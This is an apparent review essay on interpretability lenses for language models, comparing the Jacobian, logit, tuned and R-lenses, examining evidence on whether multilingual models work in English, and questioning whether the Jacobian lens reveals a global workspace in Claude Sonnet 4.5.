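The Jacobian lens treats the Mars example differently. If x is 1 and we raise it to 1.01, the score for *Mars* rises by 0.01. The score for *red* doesn't move, because x was already above 0.5 and the later layer adds the same 3 as before. The derivatives are 1 for *Mars* and 0 for *red*, so the lens gives *Mars*. More generally, a tiny change doesn't switch further processing on or off, so a derivative mostly follows what the model would carry forward anyway, while a regression also includes whatever that processing usually produces.

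The Jacobian lens multiplies J by the whole activation h, which isn't small, so it assumes that a derivative describing small changes to h still holds at that scale. It also assumes that the average over contexts fairly describes what happens in each one.

Details of the calculation can affect the average too. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the published formula averages over later positions, while the released code sums over them. Summing gives early positions more weight than averaging separately for each position would, because early positions have more later positions to affect. The normalisation would remove a constant factor in J, but it doesn't remove this difference in weighting. The code also leaves out the first 16 positions of each passage, where activations are unusual.

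### How good is the evidence for the Jacobian lens?

Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts on which the model needs an unspoken intermediate word, such as "Mars". They counted a success when the word appeared among a lens's top tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets, including the multi-step questions, and larger on the other four, which included arithmetic and poetry.

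The comparison favours a lens designed to find intermediates over one designed to predict outputs. On two of the sets, the researchers applied the lenses at a full stop or a line break, where the next token carries little information about the problem, and the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. Every intermediate was also a single token, and the Jacobian lens can directly identify only single-token words.

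The interventions are better evidence. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word from the activation changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction for that word. Swapping one intermediate word for another also changed the final answer to match more often with the Jacobian lens than with the other two. At least for these prompts, the Jacobian lens's directions are closer to what the model uses.

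The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, below even the logit lens at most layers. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, since the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that best revealed the intermediates. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) treats the two fitted lenses as complementary because they suit different questions. That seems right, provided researchers say which question they are asking. The tuned lens is a good choice for studying when a model's output becomes predictable.

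### The contribution of future tokens

Another difference is that the Jacobian lens includes effects on later tokens, whereas the logit lens scores only the next one. Suppose a model is processing "Michael Jordan" in a sentence that will end by asking which sport he plays. "Basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan" but quite likely to come later. The Jacobian lens can therefore show "basketball" at "Jordan", where the logit lens would rank it low.

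To separate the two differences, Gurnee and colleagues also computed a version of J that keeps only the effect on the current position. This version beat the logit lens only slightly at recovering intermediates, so most of the measured gain came from counting later tokens rather than correcting the coordinates. The score may understate the benefit of the correction, because an intermediate counts as found if it appears at any layer, and many are still present in the late layers where the logit lens works well. In their experience, the current-position version was clearer than the logit lens in earlier layers.

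The later positions that contribute most to J are mostly nearby. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the derivative for every pair of positions and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs were at or near the same position, and others involved a few special positions that affected many later ones or took in information from many earlier ones. The lens recovered intermediates better when they built J from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest derivatives, so the full average seems to include considerable noise.

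### When a derivative behaves like a regression

Yan and colleagues also proved a result that complicates the account of skipping ahead. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average Jacobian is exactly equal to the slope of the best least-squares fit:

average of ∂f/∂h = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

Here f(h) is the average final activation at the current and later positions, and Cov is the covariance. The right-hand side is the usual formula for linear regression.

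In the Mars example, x was always 0 or 1, so a small change never crossed the threshold of 0.5. Now suppose that x follows a bell curve centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the threshold is steep but smooth. A small change in x still has no effect on *red* in most cases, but it has a large effect in the few cases where x is close to the threshold. The average derivative is about 2.4 for *red*, the same as the regression slope, and 1 for *Mars*, so the Jacobian lens would now also skip ahead to *red*.

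Whether it skips ahead in practice therefore depends partly on how activations are distributed. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object to the Gaussian argument because transformer activations have heavy tails and a few enormous values. The objection is sound, and it helps the Jacobian lens, because the lens's derivatives can differ from a regression when activations aren't Gaussian. The theorem also doesn't make the Jacobian and tuned lenses equivalent, because the tuned lens is trained to match next-token probabilities, not an average of future activations.

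Yan and colleagues measured the departure from their ideal case in Qwen3-8B. It grew with distance from the last layer, and they suggest this explains the lens's poor readouts in early layers. They treat the departure as error, but if a regression skips ahead, some of the difference between the average derivative and the regression may be what makes the lens useful. We can't tell from the size of the difference how much of it is harmful.

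### What the averaging removes

Ostrow and colleagues ask instead which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they split the strength of the lens's response into three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

The quantity a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final activations. Two other scores, both between 0 and 1, measure how consistent that effect is. ρ_τ(v) measures consistency from one later token to the next, and ρ_c(v) measures consistency across contexts. A document's topic should have a high ρ_τ, while the current word's part of speech should have a low one because it keeps changing.

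A direction can therefore have a strong effect in every context and still not show up in the lens. Suppose one direction raises the score for *yes* by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. A second direction that always raises the score by 0.1 has an average effect of 0.1, so the lens detects only this weaker direction. Words that reverse the meaning of what follows might work like the first direction.

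Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained on artificial sequences. By controlling how long the hidden states behind a sequence persisted and how fast they changed, they could predict how the lens would respond. In four open language models, they also found that the average Jacobian differed visibly from the Jacobians for individual contexts, so the average may not describe any actual context well.

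None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along v, so a direction that the lens picks out can account for almost all of the variance or almost none. This matters for claims about a global workspace. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the lens reveals one, but their theory implies that steady, widely usable directions will stand out in a Jacobian lens in any model that has them, because the averaging selects for them.

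### A failed test on GPT-2

An independent researcher compared the Jacobian and logit lenses on GPT-2 small and medium, which have 124 million and 355 million parameters. The researcher used 60 prompts and recorded where each lens ranked the token the model would eventually put first. The logit lens ranked this token closer to first at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer, the two lenses differed by one rank.

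This is a poor test of the main claim for the Jacobian lens, because Gurnee and colleagues had already found it to be the worst of the three at this task. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. More relevantly, the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five places further ahead, where counting future effects should have helped. But the test didn't attempt to recover an unspoken step in a calculation, which is a different task from predicting later words. A separate team broadly reproduced the published results on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 passages to compute J.

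The GPT-2 test is more useful for showing how sensitive J is to the positions it is averaged over. Increasing the number of passages used to compute J from 30 to 150 made little difference, but leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved the average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408. A handful of unusual positions had distorted the average Jacobian. The logit lens still performed better after this correction.

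When the researcher then set all but the largest 1% of the entries in J to zero, the Jacobian lens now won at 7 of 11 layers. It won because it gave only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, most of them filler such as commas and spaces. Filler is often the correct next token, so a lens can score well on rank by producing it regardless of the prompt. Comparisons by rank should therefore also count how many different tokens each lens produces.

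Repeated tokens are a problem in larger models too. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to look for hidden behaviours in altered versions of Qwen3.5-4B. It usually ranked the relevant word higher within single layers, but rarely when they combined all the layers, because the same unrelated tokens ranked highly in many of them. The Jacobian lens therefore has its own token bias, and a word appearing at many layers is weaker evidence than it seems.

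### The R-lens and early layers

The Jacobian lens is most informative in the middle of the network, from roughly 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5 according to Barez and colleagues. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the earlier layers lack content that the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read it.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports the second possibility. The R-lens uses the same formula and forward pass as the Jacobian lens, but changes how derivatives pass backwards through the model. The accompanying release, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, lists three changes. The R-lens treats the scaling factor in each normalisation as a constant, treats part of the activation function as a constant, and halves the derivative that passes back through each multiplication of two signals. These changes are meant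 to stop errors from building up over many layers. The developers say that the R-lens gives fewer irrelevant words and finds concepts that the Jacobian lens misses.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the R-lens introduces no new vocabulary or output space, and only changes which directions stand out. If this makes early layers readable, then the Jacobian lens's failure to read them was at least partly a fault of the lens. However, the altered derivatives no longer measure the true effect of a small change, which was the main argument for using derivatives. Clearer words don't compensate for this, because people find clear words more convincing whether or not the model uses them. The best check would be to change the activation along the R-lens's early-layer directions and see whether the output changes as expected.

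Another variant, the J++-lens, goes further towards choosing the map by its results. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, its developers sort activations into eight clusters, compute an average Jacobian for each, and combine the eight using weights fitted on labelled tasks to best recover known intermediate steps. This may well produce a better lens, but its success at finding intermediate steps is partly a result of the fitting, so only new kinds of task can test it fairly.

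| Lens | What it assumes | What it cannot show | False finding it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Middle layers hold concepts along the same directions as the last layer | Concepts held along other directions | A concept arrives late, or the lens's favourite tokens dominate the middle layers |
| Tuned lens | The model's eventual output is the right description of a middle activation | Whether the model has computed the answer yet | The model knows the answer early |
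| Jacobian lens | The average effect of small changes describes the whole activation in every context | Concepts with no single token, or with effects that cancel out across contexts | The model works mainly with steady concepts that it could put into words |
| R-lens | Altered derivatives follow the content of an activation better than true ones | The true effect of a small change | Early layers contain clear concepts that the model uses |

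## Do multilingual models work in English, or does the lens favour English?

When a model reads and writes in other languages, lenses applied to its middle layers often produce English words. The model may represent meanings in something close to English, or the lens may be translating activations that aren't specific to any language into English words. Experiments since 2024 suggest that models largely use the same representations of meaning across languages, and that how English these representations look depends heavily on the readout.

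### English words in Llama-2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, a family of Meta models whose training text was 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur* ("flower"), for the model to translate as 花. Many tokens occur in several languages, so they chose 139 single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations. They could then compare the logit lens's probabilities for "flower" and 花 at every layer.

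In models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70. The pattern was the same when the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, and results for German, French and Russian were similar.

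The exception was Chinese when the model only had to repeat a word. The Chinese word rose at least as fast as the English one, whereas in the other languages English still came first. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that this explains the exception, and that the detour through English is shorter where a language has tokens of its own. If so, part of the effect comes from the model's vocabulary.

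They deliberately avoided the tuned lens, which could skip ahead to the Chinese answer and hide an English intermediate step.

### How a neutral activation can read as English

Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama-2 works with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and back. They also measured how closely the activations line up with the vocabulary rows overall, as a percentage of how closely the rows line up with one another. In the largest model, this stayed at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese words replaced English ones in the lens's output. So while the lens was giving English words, most of the activation pointed in directions that the lens can't read.

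A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose an activation has two entries, one for the concept of a flower and one for language, which is positive for English and negative for Chinese. The row for "flower" is (0.8, 0.6) and the row for 花 is (0.6, −0.8), so both have length 1. The activation (10, 0) favours neither language, but the scores are 8 for "flower" and 6 for 花, so the lens gives "flower" about seven times the probability of 花. If a later layer subtracts 5 from the language entry, the scores become 5 and 10, and the model outputs 花. The lens shows English followed by Chinese, although the language entry was never positive.

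The English bias in this example is entirely in the unembedding matrix, where the English row has a larger share of the concept. That would still be a real property of the model, and training mostly on English could well produce it. But an activation that itself favours English, such as (10, 3), would also give "flower", so the logit lens can't distinguish the two cases.

### Longer texts and steering

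Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) go further in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, arguing that models make their main decisions about meaning in an English-centred space. They had four newer models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared inside the model. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model trained on the most languages.

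In Llama and Aya, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while articles and prepositions seldom did. This counts against the simplest kind of lens bias, in which the lens favours all English tokens, because we would then expect "the" and "of" to appear at least as readily as "water" and "lake". However, the published percentages cover only English equivalents, so we lack a useful baseline, such as how often the lens would give a French word while the model writes Mandarin.

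Schut and colleagues also ran a test without a lens. They added a steering vector for a topic, such as animals, and checked whether the topic's word appeared in the output. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language. They argue that in a universal concept space, the language of the sentences wouldn't matter.

That doesn't quite follow, because a model that knows English best may represent a topic more precisely when it reads English. The same number of example sentences would then give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, since other work the paper cites found that English vectors were only as good as vectors from the target language, or slightly better.

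Their experiment on facts is more consistent with a space shared across languages. They took a model's activations for the same fact, such as the capital of Canada, in two languages and mixed them in varying proportions. Accuracy on the mixtures was generally between the accuracies for the two languages. When they mixed German with English, Llama-3.1-70B mostly answered in English. So the model seems to represent the fact in a form common to both languages and to default to English when it answers.

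### English in Claude's middle layers

The Jacobian lens gives English words too. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). It answered 大 ("big"), and in the middle layers the lens gave "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. When they swapped the lens vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). They take this to suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English".

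The swap is good evidence that the model uses the concept, but it doesn't show that the concept is in English. Swapping two lens vectors moves the activation only along the difference between them, so anything they share cancels out, including whatever makes them both English.

The toy example shows this if "big" and "long" each get an entry and language stays as the third. The row for "big" is then (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the row for "long" is (0, 0.8, 0.6). The swap turns the activation (10, 0, 0), which represents bigness in no particular language, into (0, 10, 0), which represents length in no particular language. If each Chinese row has the same concept entries as its English equivalent, only smaller, the Chinese answer changes from 大 to 长, as it did in Claude.

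The lens also gave the word "Chinese" on this prompt. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a record of the language to translate into, but it fits equally well with the model storing a language-neutral concept alongside a separate marker for the output language.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found that when Llama-3 processes arithmetic or code, its activations are often closest to English tokens with a related meaning. Models that take images or audio behave similarly. An image has no language to translate from, so the English token is best understood as a label for its content. Interventions on one kind of input also had predictable effects on outputs of another kind, which is evidence that the model uses a shared representation.

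### Three readouts of the same activations

If English readouts show which language a model works in, other methods of identifying that language should agree. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares three such methods on the same activations, using up to 12 models and 27 languages.

The first two use the vocabulary, through either the logit lens or a tuned lens. When the correct answer is known in every language, they add up the lens's probabilities for all the tokens that could begin the answer in each language, then divide each language's sum by the total across languages. For example, if the tokens for the English answer have a combined probability of 0.3 and those for the Turkish and French answers have 0.1 each, English gets a share of 60%. For ordinary text, they use the lens to generate a short continuation from a middle layer and identify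 its language with a separate classifier. They fitted their tuned lenses on text balanced across 27 languages.

The third method, a Gaussian mixture, doesn't use the vocabulary. At each layer, it describes the activations for each language as a cloud with a centre μ and a spread Σ, estimated from at most 100 texts. The share of language ℓ for a new activation h is

q(ℓ) = N(h; μ_ℓ, Σ_ℓ) / Σₖ N(h; μₖ, Σₖ),

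where N is the density of a bell curve in many dimensions and the sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate languages. A high share for Turkish means that h resembles the model's activations on Turkish text, whether or not a lens would give Turkish words.

On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English a much larger share than the other methods did. The tuned lens and the Gaussian mixture both favoured the language of the question. The differences also varied by model. The questions come from INCLUDE, a test that covers 44 language groups in full. The table orders five of the models by their accuracy on INCLUDE.

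| Model | Accuracy on INCLUDE | Readout through the vocabulary | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | English often keeps a high probability, even in translation between two other languages | Some activations look English, others resemble a third language |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | Other languages sometimes dominate, and slightly more often as training goes on | One language clearly dominates at nearly every layer |
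| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | English is weaker than in Llama-2 | Activations look English for a limited stretch of layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.9% | English is still strong between 50% and 75% of the depth | The question's language already leads at that depth |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Little English, and the target language appears earlier | When another language dominates, it is almost never English |

The tuned lens's result is weak evidence against the model working in English, because Wendler and colleagues predicted that result for a lens trained to match the output. The Gaussian mixture has a different bias. A model processing Turkish has to keep some record that the text is Turkish, even if it works out the answer in another form, and that record alone would make its activations resemble those on other Turkish text.

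The mixture's confidence is also easy to overrate, because the mixture treats the dimensions as independent. If each of 200 dimensions favours Turkish by only 5%, the combined odds are about 17,000 to 1. Real dimensions are rarely independent, so the true odds would usually be much lower.

The results also depend on the list of candidate languages. When Bayazit and colleagues compared 21 candidates instead of 9, the leading language generally had a smaller share and more often differed from the language of the text. They acknowledge that without a known right answer, they can't say which method is most accurate. But the English share measured by the logit lens tends to be smaller in more multilingual models, which a fixed bias in the method wouldn't explain. The training data probably affects how close the activations are to English words.

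### A lens fitted on Chinese gives Chinese words

Bayazit and colleagues changed the readout method, whereas *Sparse Readout Prism* changed only the corpus used to fit the lens. It fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones, then applied both to the same activations at the end of each of 80 prompts.

On Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens for 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. To check for ordinary sampling variation, the researchers also fitted pairs of lenses on separate sets of texts in the same language, and these pairs disagreed on only 1% to 10% of prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts, and using 300 texts for each lens made little difference. English and German share an alphabet, but their lenses still disagreed on up to 87% of prompts at the earliest layer tested.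 At the latest layer, they disagreed on less than 30%.

One prompt says in Chinese that the capital of China is Beijing, then asks for the capital of the UK. For the same activation at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens gives "London" and the Chinese lens gives 伦敦, the Chinese name for London.

The toy example suggests why. A Jacobian lens averages the effect of small changes on the final activation, and in Chinese text the later layers presumably turn concepts into Chinese words. Suppose that for each unit of the flower concept, the later layers add 0.5 to the language entry in English text and subtract 0.5 in Chinese text. The English lens then turns the neutral activation (10, 0) into (10, 5), which scores 11 for "flower" and 2 for 花. The Chinese lens turns it into (10, −5), which scores 5 for "flower" and 10 for 花.

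Gurnee and colleagues fitted their lens for Claude on text resembling pretraining data. If most of that text was in English, we would expect the lens to produce English words even where Claude's activations are neutral between languages. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script across the tested layers was Latin for the English lens and Chinese for the Chinese one, although this happened less often with 300 texts. The language of a fitted lens's top token is therefore poor evidence of the language the model works in.

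**What the two lenses agree on.** To find out whether "London" and 伦敦 have anything in common, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix W_U, where most sparse autoencoders learn from activations. It approximates each row as the average row plus a weighted sum of a few learned directions, or features. The contribution of a feature to a token's score is then

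(weight of the feature in the token's row) × (feature direction · activation after the lens's map).

In the London example, as in many others, the same feature contributes most to both tokens. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most under both lenses for 75% of prompts. Among all the cases with different top tokens, the same feature contributed most in 44% on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral.

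The researchers also compared the full lists of contributions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses, 0.98 to 0.99 between two lenses fitted in the same language on Ministral, and below 0.10 for unrelated concepts. So changing the fitting corpus seems to affect the language of the readout more than its meaning.

This agreement is encouraging, but the features come from the vocabulary rows, so a shared feature shows only that the two readouts rely on a common part of those rows. The researchers didn't test whether the model uses that part. At the earliest layers tested, where the top tokens differed most, the English and Chinese lenses shared a top feature for only 26% to 45% of prompts.

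### Do English tokens have longer rows?

An outside reviewer of the workspace paper suggested another reason for English readouts. The rows for English tokens in the unembedding matrix may have larger norms, which would put those tokens at the top of the list more often. The reviewer still thought that Claude probably represents things in English by default.

None of these studies tests the idea by comparing row lengths across languages. Wendler and colleagues report that the rows in the largest Llama-2 model average 1.52 in length, with a standard deviation of 0.23, but don't give separate figures for English and Chinese.

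Row lengths vary enough that the effect could matter. Suppose the rows for "flower" and 花 line up equally well with an activation, but the row for 花 has average length and the row for "flower" is one standard deviation longer. If 花 scores 10, "flower" scores about 11.5, which gives it roughly four and a half times the probability. But nobody has shown that English rows are longer, and we can't infer it from the frequency of English words, because the relation between frequency and row length differs between OLMo-1B and GPT-2.

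Row length also can't be the whole explanation, because it could place "flower" above 花 but not make the lens pick "flower" from among thousands of other English words. The English and Chinese lenses in *Sparse Readout Prism* use the same matrix W_U, so the difference between their readouts must come from the fitted maps. For the logit lens, researchers could easily test the effect of row length directly by repeating Wendler and colleagues' experiment with every row rescaled to the same length, or with only pairs of translations whose rows have similar length.

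### Moving meanings between languages

Activation patching avoids the vocabulary rows as a readout of the middle layers. Researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and look at what the model then writes. (Patching has problems of its own, but a preference for English tokens in a lens isn't one of them.)

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used activation patching in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). In one experiment, the first prompt asks for the Italian translation of a German word, and the second asks for the Chinese translation of a French word with a different meaning. They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and measured the probability of each meaning in each language. If the model then gives the German word's meaning in Chinese, the copied activation has changed the meaning of the output but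 not its language.

An earlier version of the work, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, presents this as a test of the concept space that Wendler and colleagues proposed. The researchers concluded that models have language-neutral representations of concepts. They got consistent results when they inserted the activations into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a word. Bayazit and colleagues are more cautious, saying the evidence suggests that meaning and language are partly separable.

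To reconcile this with their own results, Schut and colleagues suggest that a model may contain a neutral representation without relying on it in open-ended writing, which may not resemble a task with one correct word. This is possible, but their steering results could also arise because English examples give better steering vectors.

### An early switch to English

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to find out when a model determines the language of its output and when it determines the content. They looked for passages that a model translates well in one direction (such as Hindi to English) and badly in another (such as Kashmiri to Chinese). They copied the last token's activation from the good run into the bad run, again one layer at a time.

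The copied activation could contain the meaning of the passage, the choice of language, or both. To tell these apart, the researchers also tried an activation from a different passage, an average over many passages, and the average difference between good and bad runs. Only the activation from the matching passage should transfer its meaning, but all four could transfer a language.

In Gemma-3-4B, copying activations from runs that translate into English did very little before layer 15. Copying from the matching passage raised the output's similarity to the correct English translation by 8.0 points on a 100-point scale at layer 15 and by 28.5 at layer 16. Copying from a different passage raised it by 7.8 and 28.5, so the meaning of the copied passage made almost no difference at these layers. Between 68% and 94% of outputs were in English, depending on the pair of translation directions.

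At layer 17, the matching passage began to do better than the others. The same happened on reading questions with four options, where accuracy when copying from the matching question rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. When copying from a different question, accuracy stayed at about 26%, close to guessing. The order was the same in all three models, although the switch to English was more gradual in Llama.

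| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Meaning transfers | Other target languages settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | Layer 18 | Layer 19 | Layer 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |

Qian and Scherrer describe this as a default, before the content, to English and other widely used languages in the Latin script. When the good run translated into other languages, the switch mostly came at layers 22 to 24 in Gemma and affected fewer outputs. The switch worked for 44% of outputs when they tried to replace Khmer with Chinese, but only 8% when they tried Ukrainian with Russian.

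The early switch is real, but it isn't quite evidence that English is the default. The activations that produced it came from runs with English as the target, so we would expect them to carry a signal for English. To show a default, we would need the same signal in runs with other targets, and Qian and Scherrer rely on the logit lens for that evidence. In translation from English to Norwegian Nynorsk, the total probability of common English function words rises from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then falls to 0.03 by the end.

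That agrees with the patching results, but it again relies on the lens, which may favour English. The source text in this example is also English, which could by itself put English words in the middle layers. A better test would copy activations at layer 16 from, say, a Hindi-to-Chinese translation and count how many outputs switch to English.

The experiment also shows that someone looking only at selected sparse autoencoder latents might have concluded that there was no early English signal. In Gemma, Qian and Scherrer tried to reproduce the switch by changing a few latents that they had matched to the languages by hand. English appeared in only 0% to 5% of outputs, compared with 76% to 97% when they copied whole activations.

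### Which claim survives

Little evidence supports the claim that multilingual models translate the prompt into English words, reason in them and translate the answer back. The English words that the lens shows could come from language-neutral activations, and the swaps that seem to confirm the claim would work on language-neutral activations too.

A weaker claim fits the evidence much better. In models trained mostly on English, the middle layers represent the meanings of content words in a form that is largely shared between languages, and the model's unembedding matrix scores English words for those meanings above their translations. English also seems to be a common fallback when the output language is unclear. Wendler and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2024. The claim describes Llama-2 fairly well and Apertus poorly.

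It is still unclear whether the shared representations themselves lean towards English. Schut and colleagues' steering results suggest that they do, but English sentences may just give cleaner vectors. A repeat would have to rule this out, perhaps by using more example sentences for the other languages until their vectors are as reliable as the English ones, then checking whether English still steers better.

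## Does the Jacobian lens reveal a workspace in the model or create one?

Global workspace theory describes the brain as many specialised processors working in parallel, plus a shared workspace that holds very little at a time. Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to all the processors, including those for speech and planning, and the theory equates this availability with conscious access. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues claim that a small part of a language model's activations, organised by words, plays a similar role. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

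Researchers found the workspace with the Jacobian lens, which picks out directions by their average effect on the words a model produces. Directions chosen this way are bound to be related to the model's output. Some of the workspace's apparent properties may therefore come from the choice of directions, while others are real properties of the model.

### What the J-space is

For each token i in the vocabulary, the Jacobian lens gives a direction vᵢ, which is a row of the matrix W_U J. The J-space consists of all vectors of the form

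a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …,

where no weight aᵢ is negative and at most k of them are above zero. The J-space component of an activation h is the closest such vector to h, and the remainder is whatever is left. A search algorithm finds the component approximately. It picks the word direction that best fits h, then the one that best fits what is left over, and continues until it has k words. Gurnee and colleagues call the choice of k "somewhat arbitrary" and usually keep it to 25 or less.

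In the toy vocabulary, *cat* has the direction (1, 0) and *dog* has (0, 1). For the activation h = (2, 1), the J-space component is (2, 0) if k is 1, which accounts for 80% of the squared length of h. If k is 2, the component is all of h. It is also all of h if k stays at 1 but the vocabulary includes the word *pet* with the direction (2, 1). The share that falls in the J-space therefore depends on k and the vocabulary as well as on the model.

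The lens vectors typically span the whole residual stream, so the J-space is not a separate compartment within it. The remainder described as "outside the J-space" is only what a weighted sum of k lens vectors did not reproduce, and a long enough sum would reproduce it too.

### How small is it?

Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance of Claude's activations. For vectors that represent a single concept, such as a sport or a country, the median share is 6–7% at k = 16.

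Any large dictionary of directions would capture some of a vector's variance, because there are so many directions to choose from. Suppose we draw 100,000 random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions, the width of the open model Qwen3.6-27B. A rough calculation suggests that the 16 that best fit a random vector would capture about 4.5% of its variance. In a space twice as wide, they would capture about half as much. Concept vectors aren't random, so this is only a guide, but it suggests that much of the 6–7% could come from the size of the dictionary.

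The figure for whole activations already allows for this, because it measures how much the lens vectors outperform an equally large set of random directions. But activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a dictionary that favoured the directions with the most variation would outperform a random one even if it had nothing to do with words. Shuffling the words so that every lens vector had the wrong label would not change either figure.

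A richer dictionary also captures more. The paper describes an "oracle lens", which trains a model to describe activations in short phrases instead of single tokens. On Claude Haiku 4.5, these phrases explained 31% of the variance on average. This isn't directly comparable to the 10% figure, because it was measured after a rescaling that evens out the variance in all directions. But the 10% doesn't measure everything in the model that could be put into words.

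The limit on how much the J-space holds at once raises a similar problem. About 25 lens vectors typically fit an activation better than random directions do, but many of them label the same thing. After Claude read the single word "shark", the lens also gave "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far ranked in the lens's top 25 anywhere in the middle layers, and only one or two ranked there at any single layer.

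This apparent bottleneck may come partly from the lens, which can count only concepts that have a token. Anthropic published three outside reviews in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study AI consciousness, point out that a real workspace may hold many concepts that the J-space leaves out. Its capacity would then be larger than it appears through the lens.

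### Making the model say a word

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Claude answered "Soccer", and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". They acknowledge that some relationship between lens directions and Claude's answers follows from how they constructed the lens.

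They then tested whether the J-space matters more for this than other parts of the activation. To get concept vectors without using the lens, they recorded the activation just before Claude responded to "Tell me about" each concept, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder, rescaled both to the same length, and repeated the swap with each. They later ran a similar test on two-hop questions, in which the model must work out an unstated intermediate concept to reach the answer.

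| | Naming a concept | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lens vectors, k | 16 | 25 |
| Share of variance in the J-space | 6–7% | About 10–15% |
| What counts as success | New concept in the top five outputs | New answer comes first |
| Swap using pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Swap using the J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Swap using the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

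We should expect a large gap, like the one between 59% and 5%, when the task is naming a concept. The lens vector for "Rugby" measures how small changes in the activation affect the score for "Rugby" on average. A change at right angles to that vector has, to a first approximation, no average effect on the score. The split puts the part of the concept vector that raises the scores for "Rugby" and related words into the J-space component. The remainder is almost at right angles to the lens vectors for those words, so it was unlikely to make Claude say "Rugby".

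The result shows that the lens is accurate. This is informative, because an average over small changes could have failed to predict large changes on particular prompts. But the result is much weaker evidence that the model keeps reportable concepts in a special place.

The rescaling also favors the J-space component. A component with 6–7% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling both parts to the same length enlarges it nearly four times as much as the remainder. This is a fair way to compare the two kinds of direction, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its normal size.

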